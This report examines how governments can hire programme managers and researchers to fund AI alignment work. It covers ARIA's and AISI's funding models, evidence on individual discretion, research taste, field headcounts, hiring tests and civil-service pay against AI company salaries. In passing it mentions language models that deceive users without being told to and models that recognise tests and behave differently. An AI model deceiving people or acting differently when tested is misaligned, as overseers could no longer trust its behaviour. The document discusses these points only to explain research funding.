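# Recruiting programme managers and researchers who understand AI alignment into government

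## Public funding for alignment research and the people who run it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. It takes place at universities, non-profit organisations and AI companies (here, developers of the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind). Governments now fund some of it too, and they need officials who can tell a promising proposal from a weak one. Few people can do this, and AI companies want to hire many of them.

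The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, written for applicants to a British fund, divides alignment research into two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. A grant might, for example, fund work on whether anyone can determine when an AI system is lying, a question from *Interpretability* in the same agenda. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it produces an answer. Researchers can record those numbers while the model makes true and false statements, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. It is harder to show that a detector built on today's models would still work on a future model in an untested situation.

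### Panels and programme managers

Public money reaches researchers in two main ways. One is panel review, in which the funder publishes a call for proposals and outside experts score each submission against stated criteria. Officials then fund proposals roughly in order of score until the money runs out. This spreads the judgement over several people and makes favouritism harder. It also tends to reward proposals that no reviewer dislikes, a common complaint.

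The alternative is to put a programme manager in charge. This official designs a research programme, chooses which projects to fund, supervises them and stops those that fail. In the DARPA model, named after the US defence research agency that made it famous, programme managers serve fixed terms and pick and steer projects themselves. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows this model and calls its programme managers "programme directors".

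Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, explained to members of parliament how the agency's directors set up and run programmes in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). A director forms a thesis about what research could achieve, publishes it for comment and then asks for internal approval of a budget. Choosing the projects takes the director hundreds of hours. Every quarter, the director asks each team whether its project still serves the programme. The first director to launch a programme concluded within six months that two funded projects were not what they had seemed, and ARIA moved to shut them down.

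Allison Gardner, an MP, asked whether the outside experts who oversee ARIA's climate-cooling programme could stop a project. They cannot, though they see the proposals, make recommendations and may voice concerns in public at any time. Gur, ARIA's chief executive, did not want committees making the decisions because he thought they would drift to the "lowest common denominator" and narrow the range of research that ARIA funds. He was defending his own agency, and he conceded that it was in the early stages of stopping projects. He also did not dwell on the risk that a poor programme manager can waste most of a programme's budget, which is far more damage than one poor reviewer can do on a panel of five.

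ARIA's own AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, is an example of steering. The original plan included specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools for giving assurances about how other systems behave. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that general AI models then improved faster than the plan had assumed, so the programme director, David Dalrymple, dropped the investment in specialised systems and focused on broadening the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the programme will now demonstrate the tools' value in cybersecurity. It is too early to know whether this was the right decision, but a panel that scores proposals only once, at the start, would not have had the chance to make it.

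In practice the two methods overlap. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), reviewers advise and a programme officer makes the funding recommendation. Any panel also needs somebody to write the call, choose the reviewers and notice what the reviewers have missed. So a funder needs expert staff with either method, though each of them has a much more demanding job under the DARPA model.

### The public bodies

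Two British bodies fund alignment research directly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, by its own figures. It tests leading models before release, does its own research and funds outside work, including over £27 million for more than 60 projects in the first round of its *The Alignment Project*.

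ARIA has about £1 billion over five years and a broad mandate to pursue scientific breakthroughs, with AI safety as one programme among many. It funds alignment research through Safeguarded AI and is one of the backers of AISI's fund.

The American funders are larger and less focused on alignment. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a budget of around $4 billion a year and has funded related work, such as protecting machine-learning systems from deceptive inputs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports basic research, mostly at universities, and selects most projects through review panels. In 2023 it opened a programme on the safety of learning systems, partly funded by philanthropy. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, with the NSF as a partner. The Institute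 for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the plan does not bind agencies.

The third partner in that recommendation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly tests models. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it is still better known as CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as evaluations, voluntary standards and agreements with developers, and does not mention grants. IFP estimates that it has about $15 million in funding for the 2026 fiscal year and thinks it needs $84 million to do its assigned work. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman,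 complained to the Commerce Secretary that it had no permanent leader.

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission opened in 2024, is mainly a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can evaluate those models itself. Most European research funding comes through a separate programme, Horizon Europe.

CAISI and the AI Office still matter to a funder because they recruit from the same small group of people, and because bodies that test models provide some of the best-documented cases of governments hiring AI researchers. This evidence applies only partly to hiring programme managers, who have to judge work that nobody has done yet, whereas testers have to build and run experiments on existing models.

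### Research taste

Researchers call the ability to make that judgement "research taste". Someone with research taste can tell, before results are in, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines the term narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda's *My research process* extends it to every open-ended decision in a project, such as which odd result to investigate and which experiment would settle a question. The broader definition fits a programme manager better, because the job continues long after the choice of projects.

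Nanda and Olah both think research taste develops slowly, mostly through practice. Testing whether an idea was good often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Nanda adds that taste from other fields often transfers poorly or brings harmful habits with it. Both are practitioners drawing on their own experience, not on measurements, and Olah calls his piece a rough note. But if they are even approximately right, a ministry cannot teach a capable generalist this judgement in a training course.

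Suppose a university group reports a lie detector that catches 95% of a model's false statements, and asks for £500,000 to extend it to larger models. A good grants administrator can confirm that the group is eligible, that the budget adds up and that every milestone has a date. Someone with research taste would ask how the group got the model to lie. If the researchers simply instructed it to, the detector may have learned to recognise the instruction, in which case it would miss a model that deceives its users without being told to. The administrator would not find this problem in the paperwork, and the 95% figure would make the proposal look stronger than its rivals.

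Ordinary technical skill does not seem to close the gap either. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) searched IT consultancies for machine-learning researchers. It found 403 relevant firms with about 3.3 million employees, and estimated that about 1,100 of them had strong research profiles (80% interval roughly 250 to 3,200). Eight companies then attempted a three-day task, which was to implement a method for making a model unlearn information. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation for AI safety work, and three of the five scored above 90%.

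So there are capable contractors outside the field. Yet even the highly competent firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcomes and own the direction of the research. This was a small sample of eight companies and one task, and the firms' preference for direction doesn't show that they needed it. Still, the role they wanted someone else to fill is close to that of a programme manager. A funder could hire many engineers and still lack someone to decide what they should work on.

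### How many people work on technical AI safety

No official body counts alignment researchers. The most recent estimate with a published method is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category that takes in alignment research along with model testing and some security work. McAleese listed 67 active organisations and arrived at 604 full-time equivalents. For each organisation he looked at its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published output, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Sorted by type of employer, his list looks like this:

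| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Share | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 90 | 15% | Anthropic, 40 |
| University groups | about 130 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety, 20 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | AISI, 50 |
| Non-profits, start-ups and training programmes | about 330 | 55% | METR, which tests models, 31 |

A government body is the largest single employer in McAleese's count, but this is weak encouragement for public recruiters because his company figures are probably too low. He gives Google DeepMind 30 people, and a reader replied that its safety team had more than 40. He counts teams that work on safety full time, and accepts that staff who do so part of the time could add significantly to the total. Another reader noticed that his figures for past years rise with each revision, and inferred that the true current number might be 50 to 100% higher than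 his count. McAleese replied that a change in his model explains part of the rise. Taken at face value, the reader's estimate would put the 2025 total between about 900 and 1,200.

Press estimates of company safety staffing are also small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argued that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a secondhand source, she counted about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with around 200 of them at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 15. A gap that large must partly reflect different definitions. Olson's tally doesn't define "safety" and may include policy staff and people who handle everyday misuse. Replacing McAleese's company figures with hers would give a total of about 900 people, with about two-fifths at AI companies instead of 15%.

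The field has also grown since. At the 21% annual growth rate McAleese fitted to his data, 604 people in September 2025 would have grown to about 730 a year later. A range of 700 to 1,500 for late 2026 seems reasonable, though confidence in the upper end is low, and confidence in the split between employers is even lower.

The number of people a funder can recruit is much smaller, because all these counts include people in their first job as well as senior researchers, and research taste takes years to acquire. Nationality rules shrink the pool further in some places. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, for example, lists US citizenship as a condition of employment. But a funder needs few people. McAleese's list shows a single full-time equivalent at ARIA, so one good appointment or one resignation can change a national programme.

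### Four constraints on hiring

Even when a funder knows whom it wants, four constraints shape whether it can get them and keep them.

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruitment, since civil-service salaries are far below what AI companies offer the same people. ARIA (2026) argues that fixed terms push programme managers to cut projects that are not working, but fixed terms also mean that the funder loses each manager's judgement when the term ends. Secondment, in which a person works temporarily for one organisation while still employed by another, can fill a gap quickly, but the person's loyalties and next job may lie elsewhere. Conflict-of-interest rules may require people to stand aside from decisions in which they have a personal interest (recusal), sell or give up financial interests that conflict with their public duties (divestiture), or avoid dealing with, lobbying for or joining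 certain organisations for a time after changing jobs (a cooling-off period). These rules are hardest on candidates who come from AI companies or hope to return to one.

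## Defining the job and testing for research judgement

A funder has to decide what the new person will do before it can set a salary or choose a legal route. The decisions the person will make are a better guide to the job than its title, since a "programme manager" may spend £20 million on outside research or may keep a team's schedule. These decisions come in a fairly fixed order, and AISI's fund, the Alignment Project, shows how one government body divided them among its staff.

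### The decisions, in order

A programme begins with choosing a problem. Officials who lack research taste tend to pick whatever is prominent or easy to measure, then describe it so broadly that researchers can relabel work they were already doing. The mistake becomes clear when the proposals arrive and most would have been the same without the programme.

AISI wrote its agenda in-house, as sets of questions for particular disciplines. It said it had deliberately favoured areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, an outside reader's post, called the result "surprisingly theoretical / broad". The agenda posts appear on the profile of Benjamin Hilton, AISI's head of alignment, who previously worked at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, led the research. He had earlier run teams at OpenAI and DeepMind,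 as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. So AISI did not need to find government experience and research experience in one person.

The call for proposals comes next and turns the problem into rules. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. Feasibility and innovation are in tension. An official who can't tell an ambitious plan from an impossible one will favour feasibility, because a timetable is easier to check than an idea. Applicants will respond by promising a benchmark and a report by month six.

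Finding applicants takes more than publishing the call, since the people who read such calls are mostly those who have applied before. AISI drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It also held a conference in London that autumn to mix people experienced in alignment with people new to it. Judging this stage takes research taste, because the number of promising applications is a more useful measure than the total. Irving (2025) wrote that he and the alignment team considered about 100 of the 800 very promising.

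Selection had two stages. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), "research sponsors" from AISI judged the short first-stage bids, which had to pass all five criteria. Sponsors then coached the shortlisted teams for about three weeks on method, risks and budget. AISI kept each sponsor off the independent final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". The panel made recommendations, and a selection board decided. Other funders in the coalition could also apply their own scoring.

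AISI's staff seem to have done most of the choosing, although outsiders formally had the last word. Staff cut more than 800 bids to 101, rejecting about seven in eight, and helped to improve the remaining proposals before the later stage cut them to 60. The first cut also had to be quick. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, and the main sections of each bid ran to at most 1,200 words. At fifteen minutes a bid, reading them all would take about 200 hours, or a full week for five people. At that speed, a reader without research taste would favour fluent writing and familiar institutions, and nobody would notice because the good proposals that were rejected would never reach the panel.

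Supervision can still reveal a weak choice. AISI told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsor, and it pays grants monthly in arrears against milestones. But the lie-detector group from the previous section could meet every milestone while its detector recognised the researchers' instructions to lie rather than the lies themselves. A supervisor who can't spot this flaw will keep reporting that the project is going well until the funding ends.

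The last decision is whether to stop a project, leave it alone or expand it. Under AISI's guidance for applicants, the recipient reports a project that cannot be completed, and a formal review may lead to the end of funding or a request for a partial refund. That procedure may not catch a project that is running smoothly towards an uninteresting answer. ARIA's programme directors can catch such projects in their quarterly reviews, where they mark each one red, amber or green. Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agency celebrates the reds because they show that it is learning. A programme manager without research taste will mark almost no projects red, or only those that are late.

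### What is known about individual discretion

Goldstein and Kearney (2024) describe *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* as the first quantitative study of what happens when a funder lets one person choose. They used internal records from ARPA-E, an agency of the US energy department built on the DARPA model. ARPA-E collects outside reviews of every full proposal, but a programme director, typically on a three-year term, recommends which proposals to fund and need not follow the review scores. The agency's head nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the directors' choices with those a ranking by score would have produced.

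Goldstein and Kearney had data on 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 for impact, technical merit, qualifications and management plan. For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney counted the funded proposals and drew a line under the same number of top-scoring ones. In a battery programme with 74 proposals and nine awards, for example, the line fell under the ninth-highest score. They called any funded proposal below the line "promoted".

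Of 165 completed projects, worth $393 million in total, directors had chosen 55% over proposals with higher average review scores. If they had ignored the scores altogether, that share would have been about 69%. Directors often overruled the reviewers but still took the reviews into account, and each extra point in the average score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of funding.

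When the directors departed from the ranking, they tended to favour proposals with a high mark from at least one reviewer. Once that mark was taken into account, a low mark from another reviewer barely reduced the chance of funding. Marks for merit and impact predicted funding, but marks for qualifications and management hardly did. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were also more likely to be funded than others with the same average score, though only 2% of reviews used the word. In interviews, several directors described ignoring the scores and reading the comments instead. Some gave less weight to reviewers who were working outside their specialism or were known to mark harshly.

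Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference in early results between promoted projects and the others. Overall, 45% of projects led to a publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some commercial step such as private investment. Two of the 15 comparisons did show a difference, both for projects that had received a very low mark from one reviewer. Those projects were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application, and there was weaker evidence that they were less likely to produce any result.

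This is only mildly reassuring for the DARPA model. The sample is small enough that promoted projects could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to publish. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have performed, because ARPA-E didn't fund them. The records also stop within about six years of the first grants, whereas the agency's goal will take decades. The paper discloses that Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

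ARPA-E's staff have a separate power to abandon, shrink or expand a project, as described in *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020). They seem to use it. In the 2024 sample, the average project was due to last 2.2 years but ran for 2.7, and the average award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

### Whether alignment suits the DARPA model

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) argues that the ARPA model belongs where the research serves a mission, the technology is at the start of its "S-curve", and the wider innovation system is inefficient. Many technologies follow an S-curve, with slow early progress, then rapid improvement, then a plateau. An innovation system is inefficient, roughly, when promising ideas go undeveloped because no company or existing funder has enough reason to pay for them. *ARPA* (Fuchs, 2019) contrasts DARPA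 with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which backs scientists to pursue their own questions with little direction.

Alignment clearly has a mission. It also looks like an early-stage field, since researchers disagree about which approaches could work at all for very capable systems. The claim that the field is inefficient is plausible but comes largely from interested parties. Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team founded the non-profit Resolution in 2026, partly on the argument that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They were also trying to raise $100 million to $150 million for other approaches.

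The harder problem is measuring progress. ARPA-E's battery programme had a target of more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram at $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200. A director could ask each team how close it was to the target. Alignment has no comparable number. A method that makes today's models behave well in tests may fail on a more capable model that can recognise a test, and a paper showing that a popular method fails may be more valuable than one reporting success. Publications and patents are even less reliable measures of progress in alignment than they were in energy research.

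The ARPA-E evidence carries over in part. Programme managers with real discretion will probably build a different portfolio from the one a panel would choose, including more proposals that divide experts, but the ARPA-E evidence doesn't indicate that this portfolio would be better for alignment. If anything, the appointment matters more in alignment, because a poor programme manager would take longer to detect without a clear measure of success. A funder can reduce this risk cheaply by collecting outside scores before the programme manager decides and recording each decision that departs from them. In five years, somebody could then repeat Goldstein and Kearney's comparison for alignment, using expert judgements of each project's value instead of patent counts.

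### Three jobs that look alike

Funders often confuse three roles. A research leader sets scientific direction and attracts researchers. A programme manager with funding power spends money on other people's research. A technical project manager helps a team deliver work that someone else chose. AISI has advertised versions of all three, though the project manager post was in a team that tests models.

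In June 2026, AISI advertised for a *Chief Research Officer* to lead the institute alongside its director, decide where its technical work should focus and advise ministers. It wanted candidates with a substantial body of original research in advanced AI and experience of running large programmes.

AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* post, advertised that August, was a project manager's job despite its title. The holder would turn vague questions into plans, track progress and remove obstacles. Candidates didn't have to be machine-learning researchers, but AISI expected them to have their own "taste" about what is hard or speculative and what a good experiment looks like. They also needed the confidence to recommend stopping work that wasn't making progress. These qualities are also useful in someone who manages grants, but the post carried no power to award grants.

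The closest match to a funding programme manager was the 2025 Research Manager post in AISI's alignment team. The holder would manage and recruit theorists and machine-learning scientists, recommend outside projects for funding and supervise those projects.

| | Chief Research Officer | Research Manager, alignment | Technical Programme Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main decisions | Where the whole institute focuses | Which outside projects to recommend; how to run an in-house team | How to scope, sequence and track a team's work |
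| Power over grants | Indirect, through strategy | Recommends and supervises | None listed |
| Research background | Significant original research in advanced AI | Hands-on work with language models; broad knowledge of alignment | Fluency, without having to be a researcher |

Combining grant-making with managing researchers has advantages. Research taste seems to come from practice, a manager who talks to working scientists every day will stay current, and the combined post may appeal more to researchers who don't want to become full-time administrators. But either job could be full-time, and a manager with a team to recruit and coach will struggle to find the hundreds of hours that ARIA's directors put into choosing projects. A less obvious risk is that the manager comes to favour outside projects that help the in-house team. A funder with one programme should probably make grants the main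 job and protect a day or so a week for research, instead of adding grants to a management post.

### Testing for research taste

In its 2026 advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, AISI required scientists to have research taste, which it defined as the ability to identify what is important, choose productive directions and avoid dead ends. They also had to read research critically and find the holes in safety claims. Candidates could expect a technical assessment and then a research interview. For the technical programme manager, AISI used a take-home exercise, followed by an interview about it with someone already doing the job. Shortlisted candidates for chief research officer had a take-home task, a "fireside chat" and an exercise with staff, none of which was pass or fail, before a panel interview.

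A funder could adapt these into a hiring process for programme managers, starting with a research interview about the candidate's past decisions. Interviewers could ask which project the candidate abandoned and what they knew at the time, and which popular line of work they avoided and whether that has turned out well. Polished answers about successes are weak evidence of judgement, because a co-author may have contributed most to a successful paper. Gur said that ARIA's new programme directors arrive with strong ideas of their own and must develop at least one other before pursuing them. Similarly, a funder could ask candidates to sketch a programme outside their specialism, to see whether their judgement extends beyond the topic they know best.

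The work test should resemble the job as closely as possible. The funder might give a candidate six old proposals with the names removed, including one with a hidden flaw like the lie detector's, and ask how they would divide £2 million between them. The written answer matters less than it used to, because an AI model can now draft a competent review of a proposal. An interviewer can learn more in the conversation afterwards by describing an unexpected result from one of the projects and asking whether the candidate would still fund it.

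After the interview, reference checks with scientific peers can test what the candidate said against what they did. None of AISI's 2026 adverts mentions these checks as a stage. The most useful referees are people who saw the candidate make decisions, including junior colleagues and someone who disagreed with the candidate, and the best questions are about specific decisions. Resolution's founders use the phrase "meta-research taste" for the skill of recognising and promoting other people with good taste. This skill may matter more for a programme manager than being a brilliant researcher, and former students and collaborators are most likely to have seen it.

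There seems to be no published evidence that any of these tests predicts good funding decisions. They are reasonable because candidates do a sample of the work, but each test can go wrong.

The easiest mistake is to give too much weight to prestige. AISI's 2025 advert listed experience at a "top-3 AI lab" and several highlighted papers at leading conferences among the signs of a good fit. Such a record is evidence of ability, but it also reflects the candidate's colleagues, access to computing power and supervisor's choice of problem. Assessors can reduce the influence of prestige a little by removing names from the work test, and more by asking candidates what they personally decided in their research.

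A funder can also hire from one school of thought without noticing. AISI's agenda was most detailed on subjects its own teams and collaborators had worked on, including debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Irving had contributed to the theory of debate himself. AISI pointed out the imbalance and asked readers not to treat it as a ranking, and the 60 funded projects range from economics to the mathematics of training. Still, a narrower team would have found it harder to see what was missing. ARIA had a similar problem with its programme directors. About 75% of the first cohort had mainly academic backgrounds, so it recruited a second with mostly industrial ones. A funder with a single alignment post can't balance a cohort, but it can put a sceptic of the candidate's approach on the interview panel and ask the candidate to make the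 best case for a project they would reject.

The most awkward failure is a panel that cannot judge the answers. AISI could have a serving programme manager discuss the work test because it already employed some. A ministry hiring its first has nobody who can do this, and a panel of senior officials will tend to reward confidence and clear speech. To fix this, the ministry can borrow two or three experienced alignment researchers for the technical stages and give their view decisive weight on research judgement, while officials assess integrity and the ability to work in government. Choosing those researchers also takes some judgement, but the ministry can ask several rival groups whom they respect and look for names that recur.

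### Relying on outside reviewers instead

A government that doubts it can make this appointment might keep ordinary grant administrators and rely on peer reviewers for research judgement. This is much easier to staff, because an expert who would not leave a university or company may still agree to read six proposals. Rejected applicants are also more likely to accept a panel's decision than one official's.

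The evidence on whether reviewers pick the right projects is mixed. Li and Agha, in a study included in Goldstein and Kearney's literature survey, examined almost 30 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that better review scores were associated with more publications and citations. Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that scores were informative only at the very top, and not for most funded grants. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers systematically marked down more novel proposals. That is a serious weakness in a field that still needs new approaches, although some of the novel ideas reviewers dislike are bad.

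Funders can reduce this bias without handing the decision to one person. IFP has recommended that agencies try "golden tickets", which let an individual reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel doesn't favour. This would imitate the ARPA-E directors' willingness to back a proposal with one strong champion. It wouldn't help with supervising projects, because reviewers' involvement ends with the meeting and a reviewer who championed a project has little reason to admit six months later that it should stop.

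Alignment also has a shortage of reviewers. ARPA-E's 553 reviewers typically read about six proposals each over several years. At that rate, with three reviews per application, the Alignment Project's 800 applications would have needed about 400 reviewers. The technical AI safety field has perhaps 700 to 1,500 people, many of whom are junior or were applying for the money themselves. Reviewing only the 101 shortlisted proposals would take about 50 reviewers. AISI's list of advisers, which includes specialists in cryptography, psychology and machine learning, suggests that experts from neighbouring disciplines can fill some of the gap. It also includes Yoshua Bengio, who founded one of the organisations that won a grant, an overlap that is hard to avoid in so small a field. A funder can therefore find enough outside reviewers for the final round, but it will probably still need its own staff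 to shortlist the applications.

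## Setting pay against what AI companies offer

A candidate who does well in these tests probably has, or could get, an offer from an AI company. Job adverts allow only a rough comparison of salaries at a given date, because the ranges are wide and companies publish very little about the value of the shares they offer on top of salary. Most of the public-sector figures come from bodies that mainly test models, but a researcher who leaves a company for a funder faces much the same pay gap.

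### Advertised salaries in Britain

The fullest British pay scale is in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers who attack AI companies' safeguards to find weaknesses. Applications closed on 30 September 2026. Each salary combines a civil-service base with a technical allowance, which is paid as part of ordinary salary. AISI also makes pension contributions worth 28.97% of the base alone.

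| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

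The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers higher pay for a few senior posts. *Research Director* (2025), its advert for someone to lead a technical team, gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual range for senior technical staff, but AISI was willing to consider more. In June 2026 it offered its next chief research officer £230,000 to £240,000. ARIA's employees are not civil servants, so it doesn't have to fit its programme directors into civil-service grades.

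Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role is the closest company equivalent in London. A June 2026 job-board copy of the advert gives a salary of £260,000 to £370,000. An earlier version on Anthropic's own site gave £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares, so the top of the range rose by more than a third. Alignment researchers willing to train models instead could earn up to £435,000 in a London post Anthropic has advertised. Google DeepMind's London advert for alignment engineers gives no salary.

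The bottom of Anthropic's range is £115,000 above the top of AISI's ordinary scale, and £20,000 above the most AISI offered for the job of leading all its research. But Anthropic warned applicants that it was concentrating on San Francisco and might not reply about the London team unless they were an unusually strong fit. Many good researchers in Britain therefore don't have a £300,000 offer, or would have to emigrate to get one.

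### American and European pay

Most US federal staff are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Salaries include an addition for local labour costs, but they cannot exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for top officials. That limit is $197,200 in 2026. In the *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the last three steps of grade 15 all pay $197,200, so someone at step eight can get excellent reviews for years and still earn the same salary.

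CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has its own pay-for-performance system, but this has not raised the pay limit. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist at CAISI. Two months later, NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) listed a maximum of $197,200, an increase in line with a 1% federal pay rise.

Senior posts have higher limits. The unofficial *Executive & Senior Level Pay Tables* (2026) lists maximum pay for senior executives as $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system and $209,600 elsewhere. The same limits apply to senior scientists who don't manage large teams, so these posts are more relevant to a funder than the title "executive" suggests. DARPA and a few other science agencies can also hire outside the General Schedule under special authorities.

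OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* and *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* are adverts for alignment research posts in San Francisco. The second post involves studying whether people can usefully monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertises an engineering post in a similar team. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* and Google DeepMind's *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* are adverts for programme managers.

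| US post | Advertised salary | Company shares |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI AI research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 | None |
| OpenAI alignment researcher | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI researcher, monitoring of reasoning | $250,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind alignment engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI alignment programme manager | $162,000–$240,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind senior programme manager, AI safety | $183,000–$271,000 | Yes, and a bonus |

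The pay gap depends heavily on the company. OpenAI's lowest salary for an alignment researcher is well above anything on the General Schedule, while Google DeepMind's salary range for an engineer overlaps with CAISI's. At Google DeepMind, most of the difference may come from shares.

The two programme-manager salaries could easily lead a funder to overestimate how competitive a government offer of $197,200 is. OpenAI's post is mostly a project manager's job, and companies pay much more for a senior researcher's judgement. A personnel department that sets the salary by looking up "programme manager" will probably set it too low.

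In the EU, the AI Office recruited its first technology specialists in 2024 as contract agents in function group IV, the highest group for contract staff. Their basic pay starts somewhat above €4,000 a month. EU staff pay an EU tax in place of national income tax, and those who move from another country usually receive an expatriation allowance of 16%. This makes the package better than it first looks, but it is still far below company pay. The pay table is part of the EU's staff rules, so the AI Office can't change it to win over one candidate.

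### What £145,000 is worth

A fair comparison has to include pensions, because British civil service pensions are unusually generous. At Level 7, AISI pays 28.97% of £74,605 towards the pension, or about £21,600. Adding this to the £145,000 salary gives a package of about £166,600.

If AISI paid the same percentage on the whole salary, the contribution would be about £42,000 and the package about £187,000. Because the allowance doesn't count towards the pension, someone at Level 7 loses around £20,400 a year. The department does contribute on the chief research officer's whole salary. The advert for that role put the contribution at £66,631, which is 28.97% of the £230,000 salary and brings the package to about £296,600.

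These figures are the cost to the employer, and the employee may value the pension differently. The main civil-service scheme pays an inflation-linked retirement income of 2.32% of pensionable pay for each year worked. One year on a base of £74,605 adds about £1,730 a year to that income. If the whole £145,000 were pensionable, it would add about £3,360. A 55-year-old might value that highly, but a 28-year-old who plans to stay for two years probably won't. People who leave before completing two years generally get their own contributions back instead of a pension.

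### What a candidate gives up by leaving a company

Company shares make the comparison harder. An employer typically promises an employee shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, in stages over about four years. Anyone who resigns loses the shares that haven't vested. Shares that have already vested come under the rules on conflicts of interest instead.

Consider an alignment researcher at a company in London who is offered a Level 7 post at AISI. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

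- The company pays £315,000, the middle of Anthropic's advertised range, and contributes 4% to a pension. The 4% comes from an early 2025 job-board copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* and may be out of date.
- The researcher has £400,000 of unvested shares, which would vest evenly over the next four years. This figure is invented for the example.
- The share price stays the same, and nobody gets a pay rise, a bonus or new shares.
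- All figures are before tax.

The company's salary and pension contribution come to £327,600 a year, about £161,000 more than AISI's package. The shares add £100,000 a year.

| | Two years at AISI | Four years at AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and pension given up | £322,000 | £644,000 |
| Shares that would have vested in that time | £200,000 | £400,000 |
| **Total** | **£522,000** | **£1,044,000** |
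| Further shares lost if a later employer doesn't replace them | £200,000 | None |

The last row matters most to people who want to work in government for a short time. After two years, half the original shares would still have been unvested. If the researcher returns to a company without an equivalent grant, the two years cost £722,000, or £361,000 a year, compared with £261,000 a year for a four-year stay.

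The result depends heavily on the share price. The cost of two years would rise from £522,000 to £922,000 if the shares tripled in value, and fall to £322,000 if they became worthless. Someone who joined a company before a large rise in its valuation may hold many times the assumed £400,000, and a new employer is unlikely to replace those gains. Future grants, however, are uncertain. Google DeepMind tells London applicants that share awards are discretionary and that past awards create no right to more.

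Tax narrows the gap considerably. In England, income above £125,140 is taxed at 45%, plus 2% national insurance, so the £170,000 difference in salary is only about £90,000 after tax. If the shares are also taxed as income when they vest, the loss over two years is about £286,000 after tax, excluding pensions. That is still a lot of money, but perhaps manageable for someone who has already earned a company salary for several years.

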